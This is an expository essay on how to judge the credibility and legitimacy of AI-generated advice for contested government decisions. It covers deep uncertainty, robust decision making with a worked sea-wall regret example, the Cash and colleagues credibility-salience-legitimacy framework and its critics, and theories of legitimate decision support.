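# Judging the legitimacy of AI-generated advice before it is used in contested decisions

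## AI advice, contested decisions and deep uncertainty

AI advice is analysis, forecasts, scenarios or recommendations produced wholly or largely by an AI system for people who must make a decision. Examples include a ranked list of flood defences for a town council and a summary of ten thousand letters from the public. When software refuses a benefit claim without an official's involvement, the refusal is not AI advice, because nobody decides whether to follow the software's output.

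Governments often need advice on contested decisions, where the people affected disagree about values or aims as well as facts. Those people, and anyone else with a recognised part in making the decision, are its stakeholders. Stakeholders who could lose from the decision have good reason to ask who produced the advice and what it left out. Work in sustainability science suggests that knowledge influences action only if its audiences find it credible, relevant to their choices and fairly produced. Human experts have long had to meet those demands. A single AI system can now supply the summary of the evidence, the forecast and the recommendation within minutes.

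### Uses in government

Consult, a tool the UK government built for its officials, sorts public responses to consultations into themes. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reports that Consult was first used live on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received more than 2,000 responses. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes its use on a review of the water industry that received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

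Officials also compared the tool's sorting with that of two groups of experienced reviewers. Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because matching at least one of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. The F1 score, a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, is fairer. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. If experienced reviewers differ this much over what a letter is about, there is no agreed set of correct answers, and the tool's accuracy can only be measured against reviewers' conflicting judgments.

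The United Arab Emirates has moved closer to using AI for advice in the full sense. In 2025 the government announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026) describes the system the Cabinet approved in September 2026: 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their likely impact, review practice abroad and recommend what to do. Two weeks later, AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes in Abu Dhabi's executive council, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026).

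ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel told a meeting, "We want good enough." A draft rule works like a recommendation, even though it isn't labelled as one, because it selects one option and gives reasons for it, and every later reader starts from there.

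Nobody knows how common such uses are. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the British defence ministry keeps no central record and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. The choice of tool can matter too. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using AI to analyse documents and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. Officials have to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and their choice shapes the evidence a government acts on.

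### Risk, deep uncertainty and value conflict

An insurer does not know which houses will burn, but it can make a fair estimate of how many will, because it has long records and a settled idea of what causes fires. In cases of ordinary risk like this, the parties agree on how the system works and on the probabilities, so an analyst can calculate the best choice. Lempert (2015) notes that traditional methods of risk management work well when uncertainty is limited in this way. With these methods, people agree first on the assumptions and then on the decision.

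Deep uncertainty begins where that first agreement fails. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction from the American policy research institute, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables;
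- how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

A coastal town can face uncertainty about models, probabilities and values at the same time. Its advisers may disagree about which model best describes how ice sheets break up. Even if they agree on a model, they may be unable to put a probability on a metre of sea-level rise, partly because the rise depends on decisions about emissions that people have not yet made. The residents may also disagree about how much a beach is worth compared with a row of houses.

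The last item on the list is value conflict, which not every definition includes. RAND elsewhere describes deep uncertainty more narrowly, as disagreement or ignorance about actions, consequences and probabilities. There is a good case for the wider definition, because in practice the disagreements occur together and reinforce each other. But value conflict can also exist with no uncertainty at all. A council may know exactly how much a new tax will raise and who will pay it, and still divide over whether the tax is fair. Better data can reduce an ordinary risk, and may in time reduce deep uncertainty about the sea, but the council cannot use it to settle whose loss matters more.

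### Why a more capable model does not remove the problem

A reader of a mathematical proof does not need to trust its author, whether a person or a machine. Each line follows from earlier lines by stated rules, and a computer program can check the whole chain. If the check succeeds, the result holds for everyone who accepts the starting assumptions.

Most answers to policy questions cannot be checked directly. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test of an AI assistant with a group of climate scientists, distinguishes "verification-rich" tasks from "verification-poor" ones. Improving a piece of code is verification-rich because the system can change the code, run it and see at once whether it is faster, so an error does little harm. In macroeconomics, epidemiology and parts of climate science, researchers often cannot run a controlled experiment,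 and the system they study changes as they study it. Questions are verification-poor when experts can answer them only by weighing evidence that points in different directions. Many fields contain both kinds of question. Climate scientists can measure the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, for example, but they have to assess how close a tipping point is by weighing such evidence.

The results of following policy advice often arrive late and are hard to interpret. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British reform of 2014 that handed the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute a change to any one company. When the figures came, the share of offenders who reoffended had fallen slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender had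 risen by 22%. A defender and a critic could each cite an accurate figure, though Gilbert, who favours more use of AI in policymaking, has no doubt that the reform failed. She also argues that anyone working in the field could have predicted the failure, because the contracts paid for something that nobody could adequately measure. People can therefore still criticise verification-poor advice by checking its arithmetic, its sources and whether its plan is coherent, even though they cannot test its conclusion by trying it repeatedly and counting the successes.

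Published research does not supply the missing answer sheet either. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026)

A study of AI agents that check scientific claims uses three verdicts for this reason: support, refute and uncertain. The third applies when relevant evidence exists but doesn't resolve the claim. A system limited to yes or no will misclassify such claims, and many claims in policy disputes are of this type.

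A more capable model would probably help a good deal, up to a point. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, identifies two obstacles that face any reasoner, human or machine. The first is that the possible actions, sources of information and explanations multiply until nobody can work through them all. The second is deep uncertainty itself, which limits accuracy because some of what the reasoner needs to know is not available. Pilditch wrote before the current generation of models and saw no positive evidence then that models reasoned better than people on such problems, though he thought they could come to do so. Progress since then weakens any claim about what models cannot do, but the limit on accuracy remains, because no amount of reasoning can recover a fact that depends on choices people have yet to make.

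*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) suggests that skill at scientific reasoning does not carry over evenly to forecasting. The claims it tested were easy to score by the standards of policy. The researchers told the model that screened them to reject any that relied on words such as "better" or "effective" without a measurable criterion, and such words are very common in advice to governments. Hindsight is also a weak check on advice. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a Harvard Kennedy School conference that people often predict poorly and then place great confidence in the explanations they construct afterwards.

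A town that receives AI advice about its coast may have no direct way to tell whether the advice is good, even if it is better than any consultant could offer. The town has to judge the advice by its sources, its assumptions, and how people and machines produced it.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, who directs a centre for long-range policy at RAND, thinks that experts facing deep uncertainty often start from the wrong question. The usual approach, "predict then act", asks what the future will be like, then which decision is best for that future, and only then how sensitive the decision is to error in the forecast. Lempert proposes to reverse the order. In robust decision making, the analysis starts from a strategy that somebody has proposed:

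1. The stakeholders and analysts set out the decision, the goals and one or more strategies.
2. The analysts use computer models to run each strategy through many plausible futures.
3. They look for the conditions under which a strategy fails to meet the goals.
4. They revise the strategy, or design a new one, to reduce those weaknesses, and run the test again.

The aim is an option that does acceptably across many futures, even if some other option would do better in any single one. Two people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise may still accept the same plan if it copes with both of their forecasts. RAND analysts have used the method for water supply, energy and coastal planning. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, applies it to choosing a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. The computer work is part of what he calls "deliberation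 with analysis", in which stakeholders learn from the results and revise what they want to test.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain. Lempert's other work suggests that this happens because analysts underestimate the uncertainty, and events then surprise everyone who relied on them. Rival analyses also appear, and people embrace the predictions that best justify the solutions they already prefer, as Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* summarises his view. An expert who offers a single forecast in such a dispute helps one side and gives the other a reason to attack experts. *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (Lempert, 2025) proposes that experts stop asking what will happen and instead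 help find policies that turn out well whatever happens.

Lempert helped develop the method he recommends, and his account of trust needs testing on actual audiences. The method also relies on stakeholders being willing to learn from a shared analysis, and they may not be when a dispute has become a contest between worldviews. Still, his argument bears directly on AI advice, because an AI system can serve either approach. A minister can ask it to predict the most likely outcome and recommend the best response, or to search thousands of possible futures for those in which a favoured policy fails. The Emirati government's stated goal of "faster and more accurate decisions" fits the first request more easily, because a decision can be accurate only if there is a definite right answer.

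### A worked example: the sea wall

A hypothetical town on a low coast can build a sea wall, buy out the homes nearest the water, or wait. Its analysts consider two futures, low and high sea-level rise, and estimate the total cost of each option in each future, including flood damage, in millions.

| Option | Cost, low rise | Cost, high rise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wall | 60 | 70 |
| Buyout | 80 | 80 |
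| Wait | 20 | 130 |

An adviser who works by prediction needs to estimate the probability of high rise, *p*. The expected cost is 60 + 10*p* for the wall and 20 + 110*p* for waiting, so the two are equal when *p* is 0.4. The buyout costs more than the wall in either future. Residents who want the wall therefore have a motive to believe any forecast above 40%, while those who dread the bill have a motive to believe any forecast below it. If experts disagree about which side of 40% the probability falls on, both groups will be able to cite expert support.

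Regret gives the council a way to compare the options without a probability. The regret of an option in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that same future:

regret(option, future) = cost(option, future) − lowest cost available in that future

If the rise is low, waiting is the cheapest option at 20, so the wall's regret is 60 − 20 = 40. If the rise is high, the wall is the cheapest option, so its regret is 0. An option's maximum regret is the larger of its two regrets, and a cautious council can choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

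| Option | Regret, low rise | Regret, high rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wall | 40 | 0 | **40** |
| Buyout | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Under the rule, the wall is the best option, at 40 compared with 60 for each of the other two. People who disagree about *p* can all accept this result, provided they accept the costs.

Now suppose the wall would destroy the town's beach, a loss the council values at 30 million. The wall then costs 90 million with low rise and 100 million with high rise. Under high rise, the buyout becomes the cheapest option, at 80 million, and the regrets change.

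| Option | Regret, low rise | Regret, high rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wall | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Buyout | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 | **50** |

Waiting now has the lowest maximum regret, at 50, against 60 for the buyout and 70 for the wall. The advice changed only because the council changed what it counts. The physical facts are the same, and the wall would have destroyed the beach in the first calculation too. Waiting is no cheaper than before, but its maximum regret fell from 60 to 50 because the best alternative under high sea-level rise became more expensive.

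Valuing the beach at anything above 10 million is enough to move the choice from the wall to waiting. At 30 million, the wall would cost more than the buyout in both futures, so no value of *p* would favour it and a better forecast could not change that. Choosing the rule also involves a judgement. Councillors who care most about the largest bill the town could face would compare 100 for the wall, 80 for the buyout and 130 for waiting, and would choose the buyout.

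In practice, analysts using robust decision making would test many rates of sea-level rise and many values for the beach, instead of only two futures. They would also look for a fourth option, such as buying the land for a wall now and building only if tide gauge readings pass an agreed level. But somebody would still have to decide which losses to count. If the council gives an AI system the first table and asks for the smallest maximum regret, the correct answer is to build the wall. If the council includes the beach, the correct answer is to wait. Both answers would pass a check of the arithmetic, but a resident who swims there could fairly object that the first leaves out the loss of the beach.

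## The credibility, salience and legitimacy framework

The swimmer's objection to the first sea-wall table is about who chose which losses to count. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) offer a framework that separates such complaints from complaints about accuracy. They wanted to explain why environmental decision makers often lack the information they need while scientists produce information that nobody uses. Scientists had usually responded by trying to make their work more authoritative. Cash and colleagues argue that information needs salience and legitimacy as well as credibility.

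The same group's *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) claims more cautiously that efforts to use science and technology for sustainability are "more likely to be effective" when they strengthen all three attributes together. Many later authors use "relevance" instead of "salience" and call the framework CRELE.

### Judgements by an audience

Salience is the relevance of information to the choices an audience faces. A farmer deciding when to plant needs to know when the rains will start, and she cannot learn this from a forecast of the season's total rainfall. Information also loses salience if it arrives after the decision, or if it describes a whole region when the decision concerns one field.

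Credibility is an audience's judgement that information is technically adequate and its source believable. Most people cannot check a model of an aquifer themselves, so they judge it "by proxy". They ask whether scientists or interest groups controlled the work, whether people they regard as experts took part, and whether the organisation has been right before.

Legitimacy is an audience's judgement that the process behind the information was unbiased, fair and attentive to the audience's concerns. People look at who took part, who was left out and how participants were chosen. They also look at how the producers checked and released the information.

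Credibility depends on the audience, so the same document can be credible to some people and not to others. Cash and colleagues imagine a state's survey of its groundwater. State officials trust it because the state's best geologists did the work and other scientists reviewed it. Landowners above the aquifer distrust it because those geologists don't know the conditions on their land. People are also readier to find information credible or legitimate when others already do. Theories of legitimacy address the separate question of whether they should be.

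### Adding a second scientist and a second decision maker

The argument for more than one attribute starts from a simplified case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. In the coastal town, an oceanographer might advise the mayor. She studies the average sea level over a century, while he needs to know how high a storm could push the water before the next budget. Unless they talk, her work will probably lack salience, even if it is excellent, because it will answer a question he isn't asking.

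Now suppose a second scientist brings the mayor a different model and a conflicting recommendation. If both scientists address his question, he cannot use salience to choose between them. He could have doubted the credibility of a lone adviser too, but when two advisers disagree he has to judge it. Because he cannot rerun either model, he will rely on reputation, peer review and past performance.

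Legitimacy starts to matter when there is a second decision maker. Suppose the wall needs the consent of a residents' association as well as the mayor's. The mayor and the association may both trust the oceanographer and find her figures relevant. But the mayor asked her to compare building costs with flood damage, and the association wanted the comparison to include the beach. It now matters who set the question and which options were considered. The association may reject the advice even if it has no scientific reason to doubt it.

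Cash and colleagues call these cases caricatures, and in real disputes the problems rarely arise one at a time. The last step is still the important one for contested decisions. A single client who notices an omission can ask for another table, but several clients with opposed interests first have to agree on what belongs in it. An adviser who decides that alone has taken a side.

### Thresholds, tensions and complementarities

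Each attribute has a threshold below which an audience ignores the information or resists its recommendations. Strength in the other two does not make up for the shortfall. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, failed for lack of salience because its main audience, the governments that had signed the international biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had a different weakness. Its founders prioritized credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but participants from developing countries soon began to question why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

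Thresholds vary between issues and over time. The organisers of a US national assessment of climate change first brought regional stakeholders together to set the agenda, which helped with salience and legitimacy, and later gave experts more control, which helped with credibility. Cash and colleagues claim that thresholds exist but do not try to say where any of them lies.

This makes the idea rather too easy to defend. If an audience uses advice, an analyst can say that it cleared all three thresholds, and if the audience ignores it, the analyst can usually find an attribute it lacked. To test the claim properly, the analyst would have to measure the audience's judgements of the advice before learning whether the audience used it.

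Attempts to raise credibility, salience or legitimacy can raise or lower the other two, as the following summary of a table by Cash and colleagues shows.

| Attempt to raise | How it can harm the other attributes | How it can help them |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Involving decision makers makes the science look political | Local knowledge improves the science |
| Credibility | Isolating scientists cuts them off from users and shuts people out | Experts from excluded groups bring new questions and make the process fairer |
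| Legitimacy | Wider participation shifts the focus away from what a particular user needs, or makes the science look political | More decision makers and more kinds of knowledge enter the process |

Plant breeding shows how protecting credibility can reduce salience and legitimacy. Conventional breeders kept farmers out of their trials because they feared that involving them would prevent standardisation. Their research stayed credible to other scientists, but it produced crops that did not suit local conditions and lacked the taste or storage qualities that farmers wanted. The farmers also had no say in the work. CIMMYT, an international maize and wheat centre, has since tried several ways of dividing the work between farmers and scientists.

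Improving one attribute can also improve another. Before the collapse of the northern cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador, official assessments used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen complained mainly that the process was unfair, but their observations were also evidence against the offshore fleet's claim that the stock was healthy. Including those observations would have made the assessments fairer and probably more accurate.

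### Communication, translation and mediation

Cash and colleagues use the word "boundary" for the lines that separate science from policy, one discipline from another, national from local government, and scientific from local knowledge. These boundaries are useful because scientists want some distance from politics so that people will believe their results, and politicians want experts to leave decisions to elected officials. It is difficult to get information across these boundaries without destroying them. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* identifies three functions that help.

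Communication must go both ways and start early, so that users can say what they need before scientists decide which questions to study. Translation deals with differences in language and in how people interpret statements. Forecasters in southern Africa, for example, struggled to present probabilities in a form that farmers and managers could use. Plant breeders also need translation in the other direction, from farmers' knowledge into terms breeders can use.

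Mediation deals with conflicts that remain even when all sides understand each other. A mediator negotiates who controls which part of the work. For instance, farmers might choose which policies a model tests, while scientists keep control of the method and peer review. This lets farmers shape the questions while protecting the results from political pressure.

A boundary organisation does this intermediary work and gains legitimacy by being accountable to both sides. In the US Great Plains, for example, a county extension agent brings university research to farmers and answers to both a university department and the locally elected board that hires him. Such intermediaries often bring people together around a "boundary object", such as a model, forecast or report, that each side can use for its own purposes. A water manager on Guam may use a climate forecast to allocate water this season,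 while a scientist may use the same forecast to understand the climate.

*Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends several other arrangements, including research scientists who work inside the agencies that manage natural resources. Managers tend to trust scientists who work closely with them, but other stakeholders may trust those scientists less if they regard the agency as political. In the cod fishery, for example, inshore fishermen sharply criticised a Canadian scientific committee for its ties to the federal fisheries department. The department later opened its assessments to a wider group, and preliminary interviews suggested that the assessments had gained credibility and legitimacy.

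### Aquifer models and El Niño forecasts

Farmers and ranchers across much of the Great Plains draw their water from the High Plains Aquifer, and in many places they have pumped too much. In southwest Nebraska, a water management district and the local extension agent arranged for computer models of the aquifer to be built, in a collaboration that began in the 1970s. Farmers and state managers supplied the questions, such as how fast the water level would fall if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat.

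Scientists from the US Geological Survey contributed modelling skill and a network of peer reviewers. University researchers added economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measured local wells. Cash and colleagues conclude that the models met the threshold for all three attributes. They were salient because users had chosen the questions, and credible because they combined peer review with local data. They were legitimate because the process was transparent and the intermediaries were accountable to several parties.

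By the late 1990s, several districts in Texas had realised that they needed to regulate pumping, but they had few connections to university researchers, federal scientists or state managers. Their managers were ready to act but had no models to help them persuade local people that regulation was worthwhile or show which rules would work. At the end of the decade, these districts began to build the relationships that Nebraska already had.

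A second comparison concerns El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that changes rainfall in many parts of the world. In 1994, US government agencies, the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and agencies for water, farming and emergencies jointly set up the Pacific ENSO Applications Center. Its staff met regularly with the people who would use the forecasts and fed local measurements of rain and streamflow into larger climate models. The resulting forecasts were specific enough to describe conditions that users knew, such as how the flow in a particular stream would change or how rainfall would differ between two sides of an island.

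Southern Africa had no equivalent body. A climate institute based in New York took on part of the role but struggled as a foreign organisation. Forecasts often reached farmers late, and many farmers did not know how to interpret them. Cash, Borck and Patt (2006) compare the two forecasting systems in more detail in *Countering the ‘loading dock’ approach to linking science and decision making*. They use "loading dock" to mean finishing a scientific product and leaving it for users to collect.

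These comparisons show clearly how an intermediary could make a difference. A reader can trace a Nebraska farmer's question about a pumping cap into the model and back to the people who set the rules. The comparisons are also evidence against the belief that good science will reach its users without help, because forecasters in both the Pacific and southern Africa could draw on the same advances in predicting El Niño.

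These comparisons are much weaker as evidence of how large the difference is. The Pacific center served islands affiliated with the United States and had the support of American agencies. Some farmers in southern Africa may have been unable to act on any forecast, for example because they could not afford different seed. Nebraska started some twenty years before Texas, and the districts may also have differed in law or money. The researchers judged both the legitimacy of each system and its success, so one judgement could easily have influenced the other.

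A stronger test would need many districts, some with intermediaries and some without, and a separate measure of what each audience thought. It would also need to track outcomes, because the framework concerns influence, and influential advice can be bad. Cash and colleagues describe models that people on several sides could accept and use, but they do not show that the aquifer fell more slowly as a result.

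### Ambiguous terms and trade-offs

In *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015) find that these attributes help people reflect on how science reaches policy but are hard to use as criteria for evaluating it. The terms are vague and have several meanings, so evaluators have to define them for each setting. In practice, people rarely carry out such evaluations systematically.

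Two evaluators could agree about everything that happened and still classify the same failure differently, as the Global Biodiversity Assessment shows. Cash and colleagues treat its failure as a lack of salience. Interviewees in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) blamed weak links with governments and the lack of a political mandate. One of them compared it to a later biodiversity report that governments had neither requested nor been able to influence. That report lacked salience if governments never wanted the information, and it lacked legitimacy if they resented having no part in it.

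Sarkki and colleagues wanted to make the tensions in the framework more concrete. In 2011 they held two workshops of eleven people each and interviewed eight more people, all of them scientists or policymakers with long experience of biodiversity policy. Participants told stories about attempts to influence policy and explained why they had succeeded or failed. The researchers identified four trade-offs from these accounts.

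Time is the most mundane of them. Universities reward scientists for publishing papers, and officials may see long discussions of science as time away from their proper work. One participant recalled that volunteers on a two-year British ecosystem assessment were exhausted after thirteen months. Credibility suffers if the most respected people stay away, and legitimacy suffers if only a few kinds of people can spare the time to attend.

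Speed conflicts with quality in a similar way. An official told the researchers that policymakers could not wait three years for a peer-reviewed study. But hurried checking does a lot of damage when it fails. In 2007 an IPCC report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and opponents used the mistake to attack the IPCC's review process.

There is a trade-off between clarity and a full account of uncertainty. A scientist who worked on the third *Global Biodiversity Outlook* said its summary omitted uncertainties about extinction rates, although the scientists considered these among their key findings. But the simpler message about tipping points made the problem more concrete for government delegates. The remaining trade-off is between research that answers policymakers' present questions and research that scientists choose for themselves. Answering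 policymakers' questions makes advice relevant now, but it may leave emerging problems unexamined and expose the work to influence from people with an interest in the answer.

Sarkki and colleagues do not think most of these conflicts are unavoidable. Scientists who learn the policy timetable early can do careful work and still finish in time. The order in which they present results also matters. Officials wanted figures in euros from a project on the economics of biodiversity in time for the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen. The project's early, simple results won it an audience, which allowed its scientists to be more cautious later. One policymaker said that officials can handle ambiguity, and that advice claiming absolute truth was harder to use because they could only obey it or ignore it.

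The accounts of a few dozen experienced insiders in one field are enough to show that such tensions occur, but not how often. They help explain why Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing the attributes, since the right balance changes during a single decision. Some researchers now add iterativity, or repeated exchange with users, to the attributes.

### What policymakers say they want

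A more direct challenge comes from Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, who interviewed more than seventy policymakers in the urban water sector. They argue that the framework mainly reflects the way scientists see the problem. The policymakers cared most about four other qualities:

- applicability;
- comprehensiveness;
- timing;
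- accessibility.

Credibility and legitimacy ranked much lower. Dunn and Laing conclude that CRELE predicted these policymakers' concerns poorly, and question whether it helps researchers who want to influence policy.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Cash and colleagues already treat the timing of information and its fit with an audience's choices as parts of salience, and Dunn and Laing accept that their list in effect counts relevance twice. The low rank of credibility also has more than one possible explanation. Officials who receive reports only from established experts may rarely think about credibility. Thresholds would produce this pattern, because people have little reason to think about an attribute that is safely above its threshold.

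The finding on legitimacy is harder to reconcile with the framework. If officials regularly use advice without caring whether the process was fair, advice can influence action without being legitimate in their eyes, and the framework's central claim is too strong. But the original argument introduced legitimacy only when there was a second decision maker. The interviews were with policymakers, who commission and receive advice and are the least likely to feel excluded from it. Residents facing a new reservoir or a higher water bill might have given a different ranking. Dunn and Laing's evidence is therefore most relevant to routine decisions, where officials can act without persuading anyone else.

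Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replies that such evidence should not alone determine a framework's worth. He thinks that Dunn and Laing repeat some common ambiguities in the use of CRELE and overlook others in the framework itself. He also warns of dangers in replacing it with their four criteria. One can imagine a lobbyist's briefing that is applicable, comprehensive, punctual and easy to read but still rests on biased evidence. Tangney concedes that CRELE is flawed but says that it points to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

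This reply changes the question. Dunn and Laing ask what gets research used, and interviewing the people who use it is a sensible way to find out. Tangney also asks how governments ought to use evidence, which a survey of officials' preferences cannot settle. Cash and colleagues present their framework mainly as an answer to the first question, but much of its appeal comes from its bearing on the second.

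### Recent uses

The framework's vocabulary is now used well beyond its original setting. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* applies it to a tool for health-care decisions, which displays the criteria, evidence and reasons for each judgement so that people who use a decision can follow and reconsider them. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* applies it to regional hubs that help agencies manage water with data from space. According to this paper, the hubs are legitimate because they sit within respected regional institutions, credible because they work with leading scientists, and salient because users help design the services. These explanations are plausible, but they describe the hubs' design, and a respected host makes a hub legitimate, in the framework's sense, only to audiences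 who also respect that host.

Shared respect is harder to rely on than it was in 2002. Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, ask whether the model still helps amid digital change, stronger demands for equity and a "post-truth" climate. They tentatively conclude that it does, though Cash helped create the model. Judging by proxy is a weak point because, when opposing groups trust different institutions, an endorsement that raises credibility with one group may lower it with the other.

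Buntfuß and König (2026), in *Quality Management in Science Advice*, apply the framework to FORWIT, a council that has advised the Austrian government on science and innovation since 2023. Both work for FORWIT's secretariat. One of them described how the council produced two pieces of advice, and the other questioned him and took notes. They then looked for the three attributes in his account.

Soon after its first meeting, the council decided to recommend policies to whichever government emerged from the 2024 election. It began drafting before it had worked out how to ensure quality. The secretariat later searched for literature to support the existing text and added it as endnotes, which the authors call "ex-post rationalization". An attempt to bring in outside experts failed, and the council had no regular feedback from the ministries. Even if every endnote was accurate, a reader who took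 them for the reasons behind the recommendations would have been misled, because the recommendations came first.

The council worked differently when the science ministry asked for its view of an evaluation report on a university medical faculty. It applied published evaluation standards, separated its comments on method from those on substance, and made clear that it was assessing the report, not carrying out its own evaluation. Buntfuß and König found the framework difficult to apply and needed time to agree on what their material meant, much as Heink and colleagues would predict. But the framework let them compare two very different pieces of work, and they advise councils to consider all three attributes from the start.

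Buntfuß and König describe the medical-faculty case as a success, but this judgment calls for some caution because König, FORWIT's managing director, was one of the three people who wrote the advice, and the study rests on one participant's recollections. They acknowledge the risk of bias. They report that the council and the ministry considered the advice useful, but they did not ask the faculty's staff or Austria's other medical schools whether the process had been fair.

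## What it means for advice to be legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the legitimacy people attribute to advice, and surveys and experiments can measure it. Deserved legitimacy is the legitimacy advice merits by a stated standard, whether or not people grant it. The framework treats legitimacy as an audience's judgement, so if all the staff of the Austrian medical faculty had called the council's review process fair, the review would have been legitimate in the framework's sense. But the staff could still have been mistaken, since they might not have known who wrote the review or might have liked its conclusions too much to look closely.

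Whether people see advice as legitimate can depend on a detail that doesn't affect its reasoning. *What is legitimate decision support?* (Meinard and Tsoukiàs, 2022) describes a model that Tsoukiàs helped a large Italian company build for choosing software. The company's IT manager nearly dismissed it as too complicated for his staff, but changed his mind when he learned that it ran on a spreadsheet. The analysts had used a spreadsheet only because it was a quick way to make a prototype.

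Meinard and Tsoukiàs think it is impossible to leave perceived legitimacy to scientists and deserved legitimacy to philosophers. Whoever writes a survey must decide what to ask and how to interpret the answers, and those choices reflect a view of what legitimacy is. Many people also form an opinion on the matter only when a researcher asks them, and they may change it after hearing something irrelevant.

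### Advice and the decision that follows it

A body can receive legitimate advice and still make an illegitimate decision. A town council might receive careful, open advice about its sea wall and then approve the wall at a secret meeting that its own rules forbid. Even excellent advice cannot give authority to a body that has none. Hidden faults in the advice, however, do weaken the decision. If the council voted in public, by the rules, but its advisers had hidden that the beach would be lost, the councillors would not have known what they were choosing.

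A resident who calls the wall "illegitimate" could therefore be answering any of four questions.

| | Advice | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Do residents think the advisers treated them fairly? | Do residents accept the council's right to decide, and how it decided? |
| Deserved | Did the advisers meet a standard of fairness that somebody can state and defend? | Did the council have the authority to decide, and did it use that authority properly? |

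### Input, throughput and output

Input legitimacy depends on who takes part in a process and whose views it includes, while output legitimacy depends on the results. Political scientists often add throughput legitimacy, which depends on how people run the process, and especially on whether others can see what they do and hold them to account. For example, the UK government used software to sort 50,000 consultation responses about the water industry. A critic could have questioned the input by asking who had heard of the consultation in time to reply, the throughput by asking whether anyone could inspect and correct the sorting, and the output by asking whether the reforms made rivers cleaner.

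Meinard and Tsoukiàs use a simpler division between procedural theories, in which a decision's legitimacy depends on how people made it, and substantive theories, in which it depends on the outcome. The theories conflict if a majority votes to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. A procedural theorist might call the decision legitimate because a majority vote is a legitimate process, while a substantive theorist might reply that no vote can make the oppression of a minority legitimate.

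Defending the procedural view by requiring a fair process to protect everyone's basic rights brings a judgement about results into the definition of a fair process. Meinard and Tsoukiàs point out that rights concern both process and results, because who holds a right is a state of affairs, while the right itself specifies what people may do. The right to vote is a clear example.

"Epistemic" theories also combine the two views. In these theories, good procedures matter because they are the most reliable way to reach good results. A purely epistemic theory would therefore favour an AI system over a council if the system reached good results more reliably. But when answers are hard to check, nobody can easily show that the system is more reliable. People who disagree about values would also disagree about which results count as good.

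### Meinard and Tsoukiàs's theory

Meinard and Tsoukiàs propose a single theory for "decision support", the practice of using theory and data to make recommendations to people who face a problem. They have human analysts in mind, but the definition covers AI advice as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold many different views of legitimacy, and each view has limits.
2. Theories of deliberative democracy deal with a similar variety of ethical views. According to these theories, people with different values can still decide together if somebody can justify the decision to all of them.
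3. An adviser can therefore treat the rival views of legitimacy as materials for a justification, and appeal to a fair vote in one case and to people's welfare in another.
4. A justification that convinces nobody confers no legitimacy. Meinard and Tsoukiàs call this the effectiveness condition.
5. A justification that convinces people by misleading them confers none either. Misleading arguments typically stress convenient facts and leave out inconvenient ones.
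6. The adviser should therefore seek as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders and marginalised people, and defend the justification against them. This is the truthfulness condition.
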